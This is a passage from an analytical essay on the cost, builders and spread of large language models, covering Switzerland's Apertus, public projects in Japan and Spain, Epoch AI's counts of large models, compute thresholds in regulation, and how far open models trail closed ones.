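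The GH200's shared memory caused more unusual problems. Its CPU and GPU can use each other's memory, and Linux sometimes stored copies of files in the GPU's memory and failed to clear them, which left too little room for the model. The engineers cleared these copies before each job and rejected any server with less than 90% of its GPU memory free. They also turned off an NVIDIA driver feature that moved data between the two memories, because it kept interrupting the CPUs.

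Another fault crashed whole servers. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest Linux version approved for Alps still contained it, so CSCS added its own fix to NVIDIA's driver. Small control messages were also getting stuck behind bulk data on the network, which CSCS traced to a public software library with help from its suppliers.

Even after the repairs, Hernández-Cano and colleagues expected a failure every few hours, so they had the system save the model every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed. They chose this interval by weighing the seconds each save took against the work a crash would destroy. BLOOM's engineers had saved their model every three hours.

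Training went smoothly, with no large jumps in the error of the 70-billion-parameter model. The team also tried a less precise number format on the smaller model. This made training 26% faster, but after about 300 billion tokens the error rose sharply, so the team went back to an earlier copy of the model and the old format.

Sharing a national facility caused problems that a company with its own cluster would not have. When the team checked websites' crawling rules from CSCS, internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack, and a block would have cut off the centre's other users. A storm also interrupted the cooling system, which uses water from Lake Lugano. But CSCS was able to lend Apertus extra servers to meet the release date, because it can move servers between groups of users by changing their software settings. Training ran from March to early August 2025, and the whole effort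 took about eight months.

### What the computing cost

No published price exists for an hour on Alps, but the number of hours is known. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report about 6 million chip-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model. The best available price is the $2 per H100 hour that Ai2's researchers used for Olmo 3:

6 million × $2 = $12 million

The 6 million hours leave out failures, restarts and the slow early period. With those included, the team thinks that a repeat would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips:

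90 × 24 × 4,096 = 8.8 million chip-hours, or about $18 million

That is roughly what an outside customer would pay to rent the same computing. Switzerland had already bought the machine, and if owned chips cost 30% of the rental price, as Cottier assumed, the cost falls to between $3.6 million and $5.3 million. Neither range includes wages, data preparation or preliminary tests. Electricity is a small part of the total. The team estimates that the chips used 5 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $750,000 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

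The smaller model was much cheaper to train. Each chip processed about 7,000 tokens a second, so 15 trillion tokens took some 600,000 chip-hours, worth $1.2 million. That is a tenth of what Cottier thought GPT-3's final run had cost, for more than twice as much computation.

### Suppliers and a deployer, but no company developer

All 17 core team members listed in the technical report were at EPFL or ETH Zurich. The other contributors came from those two universities, CSCS, five more Swiss universities and colleges, and a research institute in Austria. The only private firm listed as an affiliation is the law firm Vischer, two of whose lawyers advised the project.

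NVIDIA made the chips, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built the computer and its network. Engineers from both companies also helped make the machine work, and Coles and colleagues call their help "instrumental". One person from NVIDIA and three from HPE co-wrote the 2026 paper on Alps, but nobody from either company co-wrote the report on the model. With BLOOM, by contrast, a company had led the training.

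Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecoms company, contributed to the initiative's funding and offers Apertus to its business customers. Outside Switzerland, the Public AI project runs the model for anyone who wants to try it. Public AI (2025) announced in *With love, from Switzerland* that Amazon Web Services and other partners were giving 115,000 chip-hours to run the finished model for the first month, about 2% of what the training took.

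The team also used work that companies had published. It started from NVIDIA's Megatron-LM code, adapted a tokenizer from the French company Mistral, and took most of its multilingual text from Hugging Face's FineWeb-2 collection. It used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to sort the examples for the last stage of training. Anyone could have downloaded these things without asking, so using them didn't make the companies partners in Cottier's sense, just as Meta's use of NVIDIA's code for OPT-175B didn't make NVIDIA a partner in that model.

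Apertus fits neither of Cottier's categories, because a university-led group built it with a state computing centre and without an AI company. Cottier had found no such case in 2022.

### The same compute as Llama, but lower scores

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024, is an unusually fair comparison for the larger Apertus because it has the same number of parameters and also trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the two took about the same compute. Before either model was trained to follow instructions, Llama scored 75.9% on MMLU, the exam-style test, and Apertus scored 65.2%. On a set of simpler tests of language and common sense, Swiss AI's *Apertus*, the model's page on Hugging Face, gives almost equal averages of 67.5 for Apertus and 67.3 for Llama.

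The next table compares the versions trained to follow instructions, using the Swiss team's own tests. When Apertus came out, Llama 3.3 was nine months old and Qwen2.5 was twelve months old, and Meta and Alibaba had both released newer models.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B (Ai2) | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Global-MMLU (MMLU in many languages) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
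| INCLUDE (regional knowledge, 44 languages) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| SwitzerlandQA (facts about Switzerland) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| HumanEval (coding, best of ten tries) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |

The company models score highest in every row, including the one about Switzerland. Apertus does better than Ai2's OLMo 2 32B in languages other than English but worse in English and mathematics, although OLMo 2 32B took only about a fifth as much compute.

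Llama 3.1 took the same compute, so a shortage of chips can't explain the gap. Part of it comes from the team's decisions to train on 1,811 languages, which left less English, and to give up text that other developers use. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also suspect that they may have set the learning rate too low throughout training. Lowering the rate at the end usually improves a model noticeably, but the 70-billion-parameter Apertus hardly improved. They didn't have time to test other rates at full size. Their suspicion fits the scores of the smaller Apertus, which reached 61.6% on MMLU before instruction training, less than four points behind the larger Apertus, which has nearly nine times as many parameters.

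The simpler explanation for Apertus's results in mathematics and programming is that most of the rival models had also learned by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, and the first Apertus had not.

A company that has trained several generations of models has already made such mistakes on the earlier ones. The Swiss group built a model at 20 times GPT-3's scale on its first attempt, but couldn't yet get as much out of the compute as Meta had a year earlier.

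### What Apertus 1.5 changed

The partners released version 1.5 in 2026. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, it accepts images and audio as well as text, reasons better, follows instructions more reliably and works better with external tools. The announcement contains no benchmark scores, so readers can't tell from it how much of the gap has closed. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, said that the team had added to the first version "rather than introducing an entirely new model". Version 1.5 therefore probably didn't involve a second full training run, but it is a sign that the group has stayed together.

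The team has also made 16 compact models, called Apertus Mini, for machines with less memory. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Such users may care more about being able to inspect and run the model themselves than about a score ten points higher on MMLU. Imanol Schlag, who leads the project with Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut, says Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models".

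### Cottier's 10% forecast

In December 2022, Cottier estimated a 10% chance that a Western state agency would provide an academic group with $10 million or more to train a large language model within five years. Apertus was released less than three years after that forecast.

Whether it counts depends on how one values computing time. Training the larger model alone took computing time worth $12 million to $18 million at the rental price. At the assumed cost of owned chips, that time was worth about half of Cottier's $10 million or less. CSCS committed more than 10 million chip-hours, worth over $20 million at the rental price, but that total also covers other models in the initiative. The ETH Board, the federal body that oversees both universities, also contributed money, but the announcement doesn't give the amount.

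The rental price is the fairer measure because Cottier based his forecast on the French state's support for BLOOM, which he valued at close to the rental price. By that measure, Apertus exceeds $10 million.

The computing time for Apertus seems to count as state support, because the machine is a national facility funded by the federal government. This is so even though CSCS is a unit of ETH Zurich, which means one part of a university was giving computing time to another. The US National Science Foundation's $75 million for Ai2 is also state support, though Ai2 is a nonprofit institute rather than a university group.

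So the event that Cottier gave a 10% chance has most likely happened. A single case can't show that the number was wrong, but his reasoning looks weaker now. He had one example to go on, and he doubted that governments would see a reason to spend so much. By 2025, several governments wanted models that worked in their own languages and didn't depend on foreign companies.

### Japan and Spain were earlier

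Apertus is the largest of these public projects, but Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), a state-funded research institute, and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), a public research centre, both passed the threshold earlier.

| Model | Released | Lead developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3 172B | December 2024 | NII | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 7 |
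| ALIA-40B (first release) | January 2025 | BSC | 40 billion | 6.9 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| ALIA-40B (finished) | 2025 | BSC | 40 billion | 9.4 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 7 |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 20 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 2026 | LLM-jp | 8.6 billion | about 12 trillion | 6.2 × 10²³ | 2 |

The Japanese model came first. NII (2024) announced the finished version on 24 December 2024, about a month before Spain's prime minister presented ALIA-40B. NII had released a preview that September, described in its *Full-Scratch Learning of a Large Language Model with Approximately 172 billion Parameters*. A model of that size passes the threshold after training on only 97 billion tokens, so the preview almost certainly qualifies.

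The preview matters because BSC released a 7-billion-parameter model in October 2024, which may have preceded the finished Japanese model by two months, but not the preview. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) lists it alongside versions with 2 and 40 billion parameters, all trained from scratch. The 7-billion-parameter model would have needed about 2.4 trillion training tokens to qualify, a modest number by BSC's standards. Abu Dhabi's Falcon 2, from May 2024, is older than all of these, but it came from a government institute with no university involved.

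Companies may have had a larger part in the Japanese project than in the Swiss one. The Japanese project grew out of LLM-jp, a study group that about 30 language researchers started in May 2023. *LLM-jp* (2024) reports more than 1,500 participants from universities and industry by the middle of 2024. NII credits its own research centre with developing the 172-billion-parameter model, but some contributors probably worked for companies. Apertus is the safer example of a model with no company among its developers, although it is later.

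The Japanese team also published two versions of LLM-jp-3 172B that had turned out much worse than expected because of problems with the training settings (NII, *Release of LLM-jp-3 172B alpha1 and alpha2*). One of them had already been trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times the compute used to train GPT-3.

Like the Swiss, BSC had its own supercomputer, but it trained its model more slowly. BSC's *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* reports that training on the first 6.9 trillion tokens took more than eight months on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer. The larger Apertus took nearly four times as much compute as that but finished in about three months. *ALIA-40b Model Card* reports that the finished BSC model was trained on a total of 9.37 trillion tokens, in 35 European languages and computer code.

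NII and the Swiss team have each called their model the largest fully open one. NII's has more parameters, but Apertus was trained with almost three times as much compute. Apertus is also easier to obtain. According to LLM-jp, people must apply for the weights of NII's 172-billion-parameter base model and may not pass them on.

LLM-jp has since dropped such conditions and moved to smaller models. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe a dense model with 8.6 billion parameters and a sparse one with 32 billion, both under Apache 2.0. They doubt that licence restrictions stop people who want to misuse a model, and think vague ones deter honest users.

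The team also refused to train on data that anyone had prepared with OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Meta's models, because those companies' terms could limit what others do with the result. This ruled out a popular collection of educational web pages that Hugging Face had filtered with the help of Meta's Llama. Although the project was meant to make Japan less dependent on foreign AI developers, the team repeated the filtering with Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that has no such terms in its licence. It then sorted 24.5 billion documents in a day and a half on 128 chips.

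## Counts of large models by type of builder, 2020 to 2025

Public institutions in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the United Arab Emirates have all trained models with more compute than GPT-3, but such projects are rare. Epoch AI searched for every AI model above 10²³ FLOP, the same threshold as Cottier's, and by the spring of 2024 had confirmed 81. It sorted them by the type of organisation that built them:

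| Builder | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 71 | 88% |
| Industry and academia together | 6 | 7% |
| Academia | 2 | 2% |
| Government | 2 | 2% |

Companies took part in at least 77 of the 81 models, or 95%.

The count covers more kinds of system than Cottier's. Language models make up 69 of the 81, and another five handle both text and images. The other seven work with images, sound or games, including the two oldest, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The first language model in the count is Google's chatbot Meena, from January 2020. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) puts Meena at 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, just above the threshold. His finding doesn't cover Meena because it came out four months before GPT-3.

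Epoch AI found two large models from 2020 (Meena and GPT-3), 21 from 2022 and 42 from 2023. Its report also gives a count of 11 for 2020, but that figure doesn't fit the rest of the text.

### How Epoch found the models

The researchers began with Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine learning research, where they looked up the top model on every benchmark with more than 100 entries, and every model with at least a billion parameters. They also searched Hugging Face, where developers share their work, for models of that size with more than 100 downloads.

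They then searched the web in 15 languages other than English, checking the first 100 results for several AI terms in each. Chinese searches on Baidu were among the most productive and turned up many models new to them. When a developer had not published a model's training compute, they estimated it.

This search was much wider than Cottier's, and it probably found a model missing from his list of thirteen. Epoch AI counts one Russian model, most likely YaLM-100B, which the internet company Yandex released in June 2022. Yandex reports training it for 65 days on 800 A100s, which would have been enough to pass the threshold even if the chips ran at 7% of their top speed. YaLM-100B still fits Cottier's finding, because a large technology company built it.

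The researchers listed another 86 models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3, that might exceed the threshold but whose developers had published too little to confirm it. The list excludes models that were unlikely to be large enough and those made by further training an existing model. Academic groups usually publish their training details, so most of the 86 probably come from companies. Industry's true share is therefore more likely to be above 88% than below it.

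By May 2025 there were at least 324 models likely to be above the threshold, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). That is roughly double the 167 confirmed and possible models of a year earlier. This comparison is fairer than one with the 81 confirmed models, because "likely" is a looser standard than "confirmed".

Epoch AI later divided the models above the threshold by country instead of by type of builder. More than half came from the United States and a quarter from China, about the same shares as in 2024. The European Union had 45 models and the United Kingdom had 42.

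### The AI Index's count of notable models

For types of builder in 2025, the best published figures are in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. It draws on Epoch's data but counts only "notable" models:

| Builder | Notable models of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 87 | 92% |
| Industry and academia together | 5 | 5% |
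| Academia | 1 | 1% |
| Other | 2 | 2% |

Industry's share is 88% in the first table and 92% in the second, but this difference doesn't show a rise because the tables cover different sets of models. The first covers every confirmed model since 2017 above a fixed amount of compute, while the second covers a single year and has no compute threshold. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it improved on the best result on a recognised benchmark, drew more than 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, cost more than $1 million to develop or was historically important. Its staff decide which models qualify.

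A small model with a clever design can be notable, while only 156 of the 324 large models that Epoch AI knew of in May 2025 were notable. Stanford HAI reports fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, although the number of models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP was still growing quickly.

The selection also seems to omit some of the public projects that matter most for Cottier's finding. Stanford HAI counts two notable European models for 2025, which may be one from Britain and one from France. If so, the count excludes both Apertus and Spain's ALIA-40B. Apertus cost far more than $1 million to train, so it should have qualified by that criterion.

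OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) released 42 of the year's 95 notable models. Tsinghua University helped build four. Only one model in the whole table is labelled academic, so at least three of Tsinghua's must be counted in other rows, most likely as joint work with companies.

### Authors, trainers and sponsors

Each model's label is based on its authors' affiliations. This works well for GPT-3 or PaLM but badly for several models with outside sponsors. GLM-130B's authors were mostly at Tsinghua, but Zhipu.AI provided the chips. One chart based on Epoch's data puts BLOOM under academia, although Hugging Face led the training and the French state supplied the computer.

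Cottier distinguishes four ways to sponsor a group's computing. A sponsor can give the group chips to keep, let it use the sponsor's chips, give it money that it may spend only on computing, or give it money intended for computing but not restricted to that use. Cottier found only the second and third among his cases. The sponsor need not appear among a paper's authors in any of the four, so a count by author affiliation can leave it out.

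Four models are enough to show how much this matters. Suppose that the two academic models in the 2024 count are BLOOM and GLM-130B, and that the two government ones are TII's Falcon-40B and Falcon-180B. Sorting those four again by who paid for the computing, and then by who ran the training, gives:

| Builder | By affiliation | By who paid for the computing | By who ran the training |
|---|---|---|---|
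| Industry | 71 | 72 | 72 |
| Industry and academia together | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Academia | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Government | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Government and industry together | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the middle column, GLM-130B moves to industry and BLOOM to government. In the last column, BLOOM moves to industry because of Hugging Face's role, and the Falcon models move to joint projects because engineers from LightOn worked on them.

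Industry's share stays at 88% or 89% throughout, but the small categories, which are the ones that could contradict Cottier, change completely. The counts are therefore good evidence that companies build most large models, but they don't reliably show whether a university or a government has ever built one alone. Answering that question requires the kind of case-by-case work that showed LightOn's role in Falcon.

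### Cottier's forecast of 20 new developers

Counts of models are also a poor measure of how many organisations can build them, because one company may release many. By April 2024 Meta had released a dozen downloadable models above the threshold, according to Epoch AI.

Cottier forecast that 20 more organisations would build GPT-3-like models by August 2024. He started with the roughly ten that had done so by August 2022, and guessed that DeepMind's cheaper recipe would let ten times as many afford such a model, because far more organisations have a little money than have a lot. He then lowered the resulting figure of 100 to allow for the shortage of skilled people.

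At least 20 newcomers trained a model above the compute threshold in time. The next table lists one dense language model for each and counts a joint project once. Mistral AI has not said how much text it used to train Mistral Large 2, but Epoch AI estimates that the training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Applying the 6ND rule to the developers' figures puts all the other models above the threshold. Stable LM 2 12B used the least compute, about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

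| Type of builder | New builders, September 2022 to August 2024 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | Alibaba (Qwen-72B), Baichuan (Baichuan 2 13B), 01.AI (Yi-34B), DeepSeek (DeepSeek LLM 67B), Kunlun (Skywork-13B), OrionStar (Orion-14B), XVERSE (XVERSE-65B) | 7 |
| American companies | Bloomberg (BloombergGPT), IBM (Granite 20B Code), MosaicML (MPT-30B), Reka (Reka Flash), ServiceNow with Hugging Face and NVIDIA (StarCoder2 15B) | 5 |
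| Companies elsewhere | LG AI Research (EXAONE 3.0), Mistral AI (Mistral Large 2), Stability AI (Stable LM 2 12B) | 3 |
| Companies with universities | Silo AI and the University of Turku (Poro 34B), Petuum and MBZUAI (K2-65B) | 2 |
| State bodies, with partners | TII (Falcon-40B), Shanghai AI Laboratory (InternLM-20B), Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and China Telecom (Tele-FLM) | 3 |

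The count of 20 is a minimum, because Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere probably qualified too but don't publish enough about their models to check. Cottier's figure of 20 was therefore somewhat low. His figure of 100 was almost certainly too high, since even the 167 confirmed and possible models as of April 2024 included many from the same few companies. He seems to have been right that cheaper computing would not be enough without people who could use it.

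Companies without a university or state partner make up 15 of the 20 builders, or 75%. Their share of models is higher, at 88%, at least partly because the big companies each release so many. The list isn't a complete count, so the exact percentage means little.

Several of the newcomers were not AI companies in the usual sense. Bloomberg sells financial data and trained its model partly on its own archive of financial documents. OrionStar makes service robots. Both had the money to train a model at this scale and did not need to be leading laboratories to do it.

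### From GPT-3's scale to the frontier

In 2020 a GPT-3-like model was a frontier model, Epoch AI's term for a model that was among the top five by training compute when it came out. The compute needed to qualify as a frontier model rises every year, while the 10²³ FLOP threshold is fixed.

Epoch AI has also listed the models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 32 times GPT-3's compute. By June 2025 it had 33. Sorting them by developer gives:

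| Developer | Home country | Models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 |
| Google | United States | 6 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 |
| Inflection AI | United States | 2 |
| Meta | United States | 2 |
| xAI | United States | 2 |
| NVIDIA | United States | 1 |
| Zhipu.AI | China | 2 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 |
| Huawei | China | 1 |
| Mistral AI | France | 2 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 |

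All twelve developers are companies. American companies built 26 of the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together built 19. The closest to a public project is Metabrain, from the oil company Aramco, because the Saudi state owns most of the company.

Many of the compute figures are rough. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 as high-precision and ten as speculative. When a developer keeps its training details secret, the researchers often estimate compute from test scores. They use models whose compute is known to fit a curve relating compute to the score on each test, then read off the compute that matches the developer's scores. In trials on models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For image and video models, which have no standard tests, they compare the quality of the results and the developers' resources.

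Errors of that size could put some models below 10²⁵ FLOP, and the researchers named 22 others that might be above it. Neither change would add a university to the table, because even Apertus 70B, the largest university-led model covered here, is below that threshold.

The highest estimate on the list is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Grok 4 followed in July and used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 and 80 times as much as Apertus.

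The costs are just as far apart. At Olmo 3's price and speed, $2 per chip-hour and about 300 trillion useful operations a second, Cottier's threshold costs about $190,000 to reach:

10²³ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $190,000

The same calculation for Grok 4 gives about $930 million. xAI owns its chips, so it probably paid less than that for the training run itself, but it had to buy the chips first. A well-funded university department could afford $190,000, but no university or nonprofit in the earlier cases has spent close to $930 million on a model.

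More developers will reach Grok 4's scale as chips improve and investment grows. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with other scenarios giving 10 and 80. By then, though, the largest models should have been trained with more compute than Grok 4.

### Who owns the AI supercomputers

Ownership of the largest AI supercomputers has also shifted towards companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Over those years, companies' share of the total computing power rose from about 40% to about 80%, and the share of governments and universities fell below 20%.

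The data cover only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing power, so the exact shares are uncertain. Public bodies usually announce their supercomputers, while companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about theirs, so the private share may be even higher than the data show.

Public machines have become more powerful, but their share has fallen because private machines have grown faster. Alps, on which the Swiss team trained Apertus, is far more powerful than anything French researchers could use for BLOOM in 2022. The largest private machine in the data, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025, nearly 19 times as many as Alps.

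If all 10,752 chips in Alps ran at the speed they reached when training Apertus, they would pass Cottier's compute threshold in under nine hours, but would need almost five years to match the compute used to train Grok 4.

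## What the pattern means for who can develop and release such models

Training a language model, running one and deciding who else gets the weights are separate abilities. Meta had all three when it built OPT-175B. A researcher who received the weights could run and adapt the model but could not have trained it, and Meta still chose who else got a copy. Only a few companies can pay for a training run as large as Grok 4's, so everyone else's access to the most capable models depends on what those companies release.

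### What it costs to run a GPT-3-like model

Cottier estimated for Rethink Priorities that the largest worthwhile deployment of a GPT-3-like model would cost about 20% as much in computing as developing it (90% interval 10% to 68%). He started from BLOOM because anyone could download it. In 2022, running it on a rented server with eight A100s cost about $240 a day and could generate about 150 million English words daily. Buying the same amount of text from GPT-3 through OpenAI's API cost about $4,000.

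He then considered two much larger uses. A disinformation campaign that wrote as much as 1% of Twitter's users did would have cost about $160,000 a year in computing. A coding assistant for a million programmers would have cost about $2 million a year. He estimated that building a GPT-3 replica from scratch cost $13 million, including experiments. Combining the two uses gave about 12% of the development cost. He raised this to 20% because two sources claimed that running models accounts for 80% to 90% of the cost of machine learning applications.

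That adjustment was far too small for the biggest products. In February 2023 Cottier added a correction saying that the most commercially successful language models take much more computing in total to run than to develop. Facebook had reported that running models used about 70% of the power capacity of its AI hardware, compared with 30% for experiments and training together. Google had reported that running models used about three fifths of its machine learning energy. Both figures cover many kinds of model, and energy is only a rough guide to computing, but they are better evidence than two imagined products.

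Cottier still thought that training was the greater barrier. A developer must pay for the whole training run before it has anything to sell, whereas it can serve its first customers from one server and add more as revenue comes in. This argument is convincing for a group that wants a model for its own use, but a company that wants to compete with OpenAI for hundreds of millions of users must also pay a large amount to serve them.

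### How many people could run one

Cottier thought that hundreds to thousands of people had the skill and money to run a GPT-3-like model once its weights were available. For BLOOM, his central estimate was 5,000 people (90% interval 100 to 45,000). He assumed that running it took a top 1% computer science graduate who had taken a course in language processing and had three months free. He scaled up the number of computer science graduates in the American workforce to the world's population, took the top 1%, and guessed that 1% of those knew enough machine learning.

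A reader replied that he had used Hugging Face's software to run Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model from Meta, in about five hours for $10. Cottier's skill requirement was therefore much too strict, which lowered his estimate. His method also assumed that the whole world trains computer scientists at the American rate, which raised it, but the true number was probably well above 5,000.

The best open models have since become harder to run. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has at least 2 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). At two bytes each, 2 trillion parameters fill 4 terabytes, which would require fifty 80-gigabyte A100s, compared with five for BLOOM. Storing each parameter less precisely reduces the number of chips, but the model still needs several expensive ones.

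Smaller models are easier to run and good enough for many purposes. One commenter on *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of benchmark results, has access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes prefers Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, which fits on one such chip. He uses it for programming when he wants to keep understanding the code, because he has to supervise the weaker model closely.

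### A release creates many users and few builders

About ten organisations had trained a GPT-3-like model by August 2022. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 researchers (200 to 3,000) were eligible to download OPT-175B, so Meta's decision to release it could multiply the number of people with direct access to such a model. The release did not give those researchers a computing cluster or a team that knew how to use one.

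People who have the weights can train the model further, as MBZUAI did with Alibaba's Qwen for the first K2 Think. Training a new model from scratch requires chips, text, working code and suitable training settings. Cottier therefore thought that published methods helped other builders more than published weights did. He estimated that a full list of training settings saves a follower about 8% of the total computing cost (1% to 20%), because finding good settings takes many trial runs. OpenAI's training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months but Meta only about two weeks, because Meta had more experienced engineers.

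Released models give later builders some help. The Swiss and Japanese public projects both used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to sort their training text, but they could do this only because they already had supercomputers.

### The case for having few builders

Cottier wanted to reduce the risks from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He thought it would help to have fewer leading developers and to slow the spread of their knowledge. He considered computing the most promising input to restrict. Datasets and ideas are easy to copy, but a large training run needs thousands of chips, each of which can only be in one place. He also expected more computing to remain essential to progress.

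If few organisations can afford the chips, governments have few to watch. The European Union's AI Act relies on this. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and it requires the model's developer to assess and reduce that risk. Epoch AI's June 2025 list had only twelve developers with models above that threshold.

American limits on chip exports are a practical test of whether restricting computing works. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how practitioners at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai repeatedly put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Chinese developers still trained their most advanced models largely on recent NVIDIA-class hardware, which they used through partners abroad. Graylin judges that the controls do hinder Chinese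 developers, but that they have learned to work around them. Some of those developers also told him that a shortage of chips leaves them less computing for safety tests. They have an obvious interest in saying so, though the trade-off is plausible.

The compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling, which is a bigger problem for the argument. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines results on many benchmarks into one score.

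| Model | Released | Weights | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
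| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute, yet gpt-oss-120b scores 15 points higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4 five months later, with less than 1% of the compute. The scores are uncertain by several points and the compute figure for Grok 4 is rough, but neither error could account for a hundredfold difference in compute. All three open models in the table are below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

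A fixed compute threshold therefore covers the most capable models at first but later misses equally capable ones trained with less compute. A government can lower the threshold, but it would soon have to supervise universities and small companies. Reaching Cottier's own threshold now costs about $190,000.

Training over the internet could weaken control further. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that developers could split a run into pieces that each stay below a legal limit, and that authorities would find such a run harder to detect or shut down. It also argues that export controls would still matter, because participants need advanced chips wherever they are. No single cluster trained Covenant-72B, for example, but its participants still needed data-centre chips.

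### How far open models trail closed ones

Limits on training do little to restrict use if the developers who can still train models release the weights publicly. Cottier wrote that it was much easier to slow the spread of GPT-3-like models when training was expensive and developers also kept the weights private. The time between the release of a closed model and that of an equally capable open one is therefore a rough measure of how long limits on training can restrict use.

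Between January and late May 2026, open models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest index score and found the most recent date on which the best model was not significantly better. An open model met this test if it came out ahead in at least 5% of repeated calculations, each on a random resample of the benchmark results, so it could pass with a lower score. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a higher score, the average lag grew to six months.

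The average gap in capability was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open model in the data, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier.

Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so the gap may have widened slightly. The researchers suspect that their method understates the gap. Open models do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and the leading companies don't always release their most capable models.

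*How far behind are open models* reports a longer lag. It sets a series of target scores on each of 17 benchmarks, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how long after the first closed model the first open model reached each target. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. In both sets the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and it has grown since.

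The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. But testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI, a closed developer, also had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which may have raised its score. The true lag in early 2026 was most likely between five and ten months.

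It may have shrunk since then. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could do many of the programming and agentic tasks (those a model carries out over many steps by itself) that had made Anthropic's closed models a commercial success. By contrast, in their view, nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

A lag of this length gives governments and companies some months to prepare for a dangerous ability, for example by fixing vulnerable software, before anyone can download a model that has it. But that is a short delay to gain from limiting who may train such models.

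### The case against having few builders

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the industry, argues that big technology companies still control large models because of the computing power and data the models require. It wants more public scrutiny of those companies. This objection is about both who decides what to research and who can check the results.

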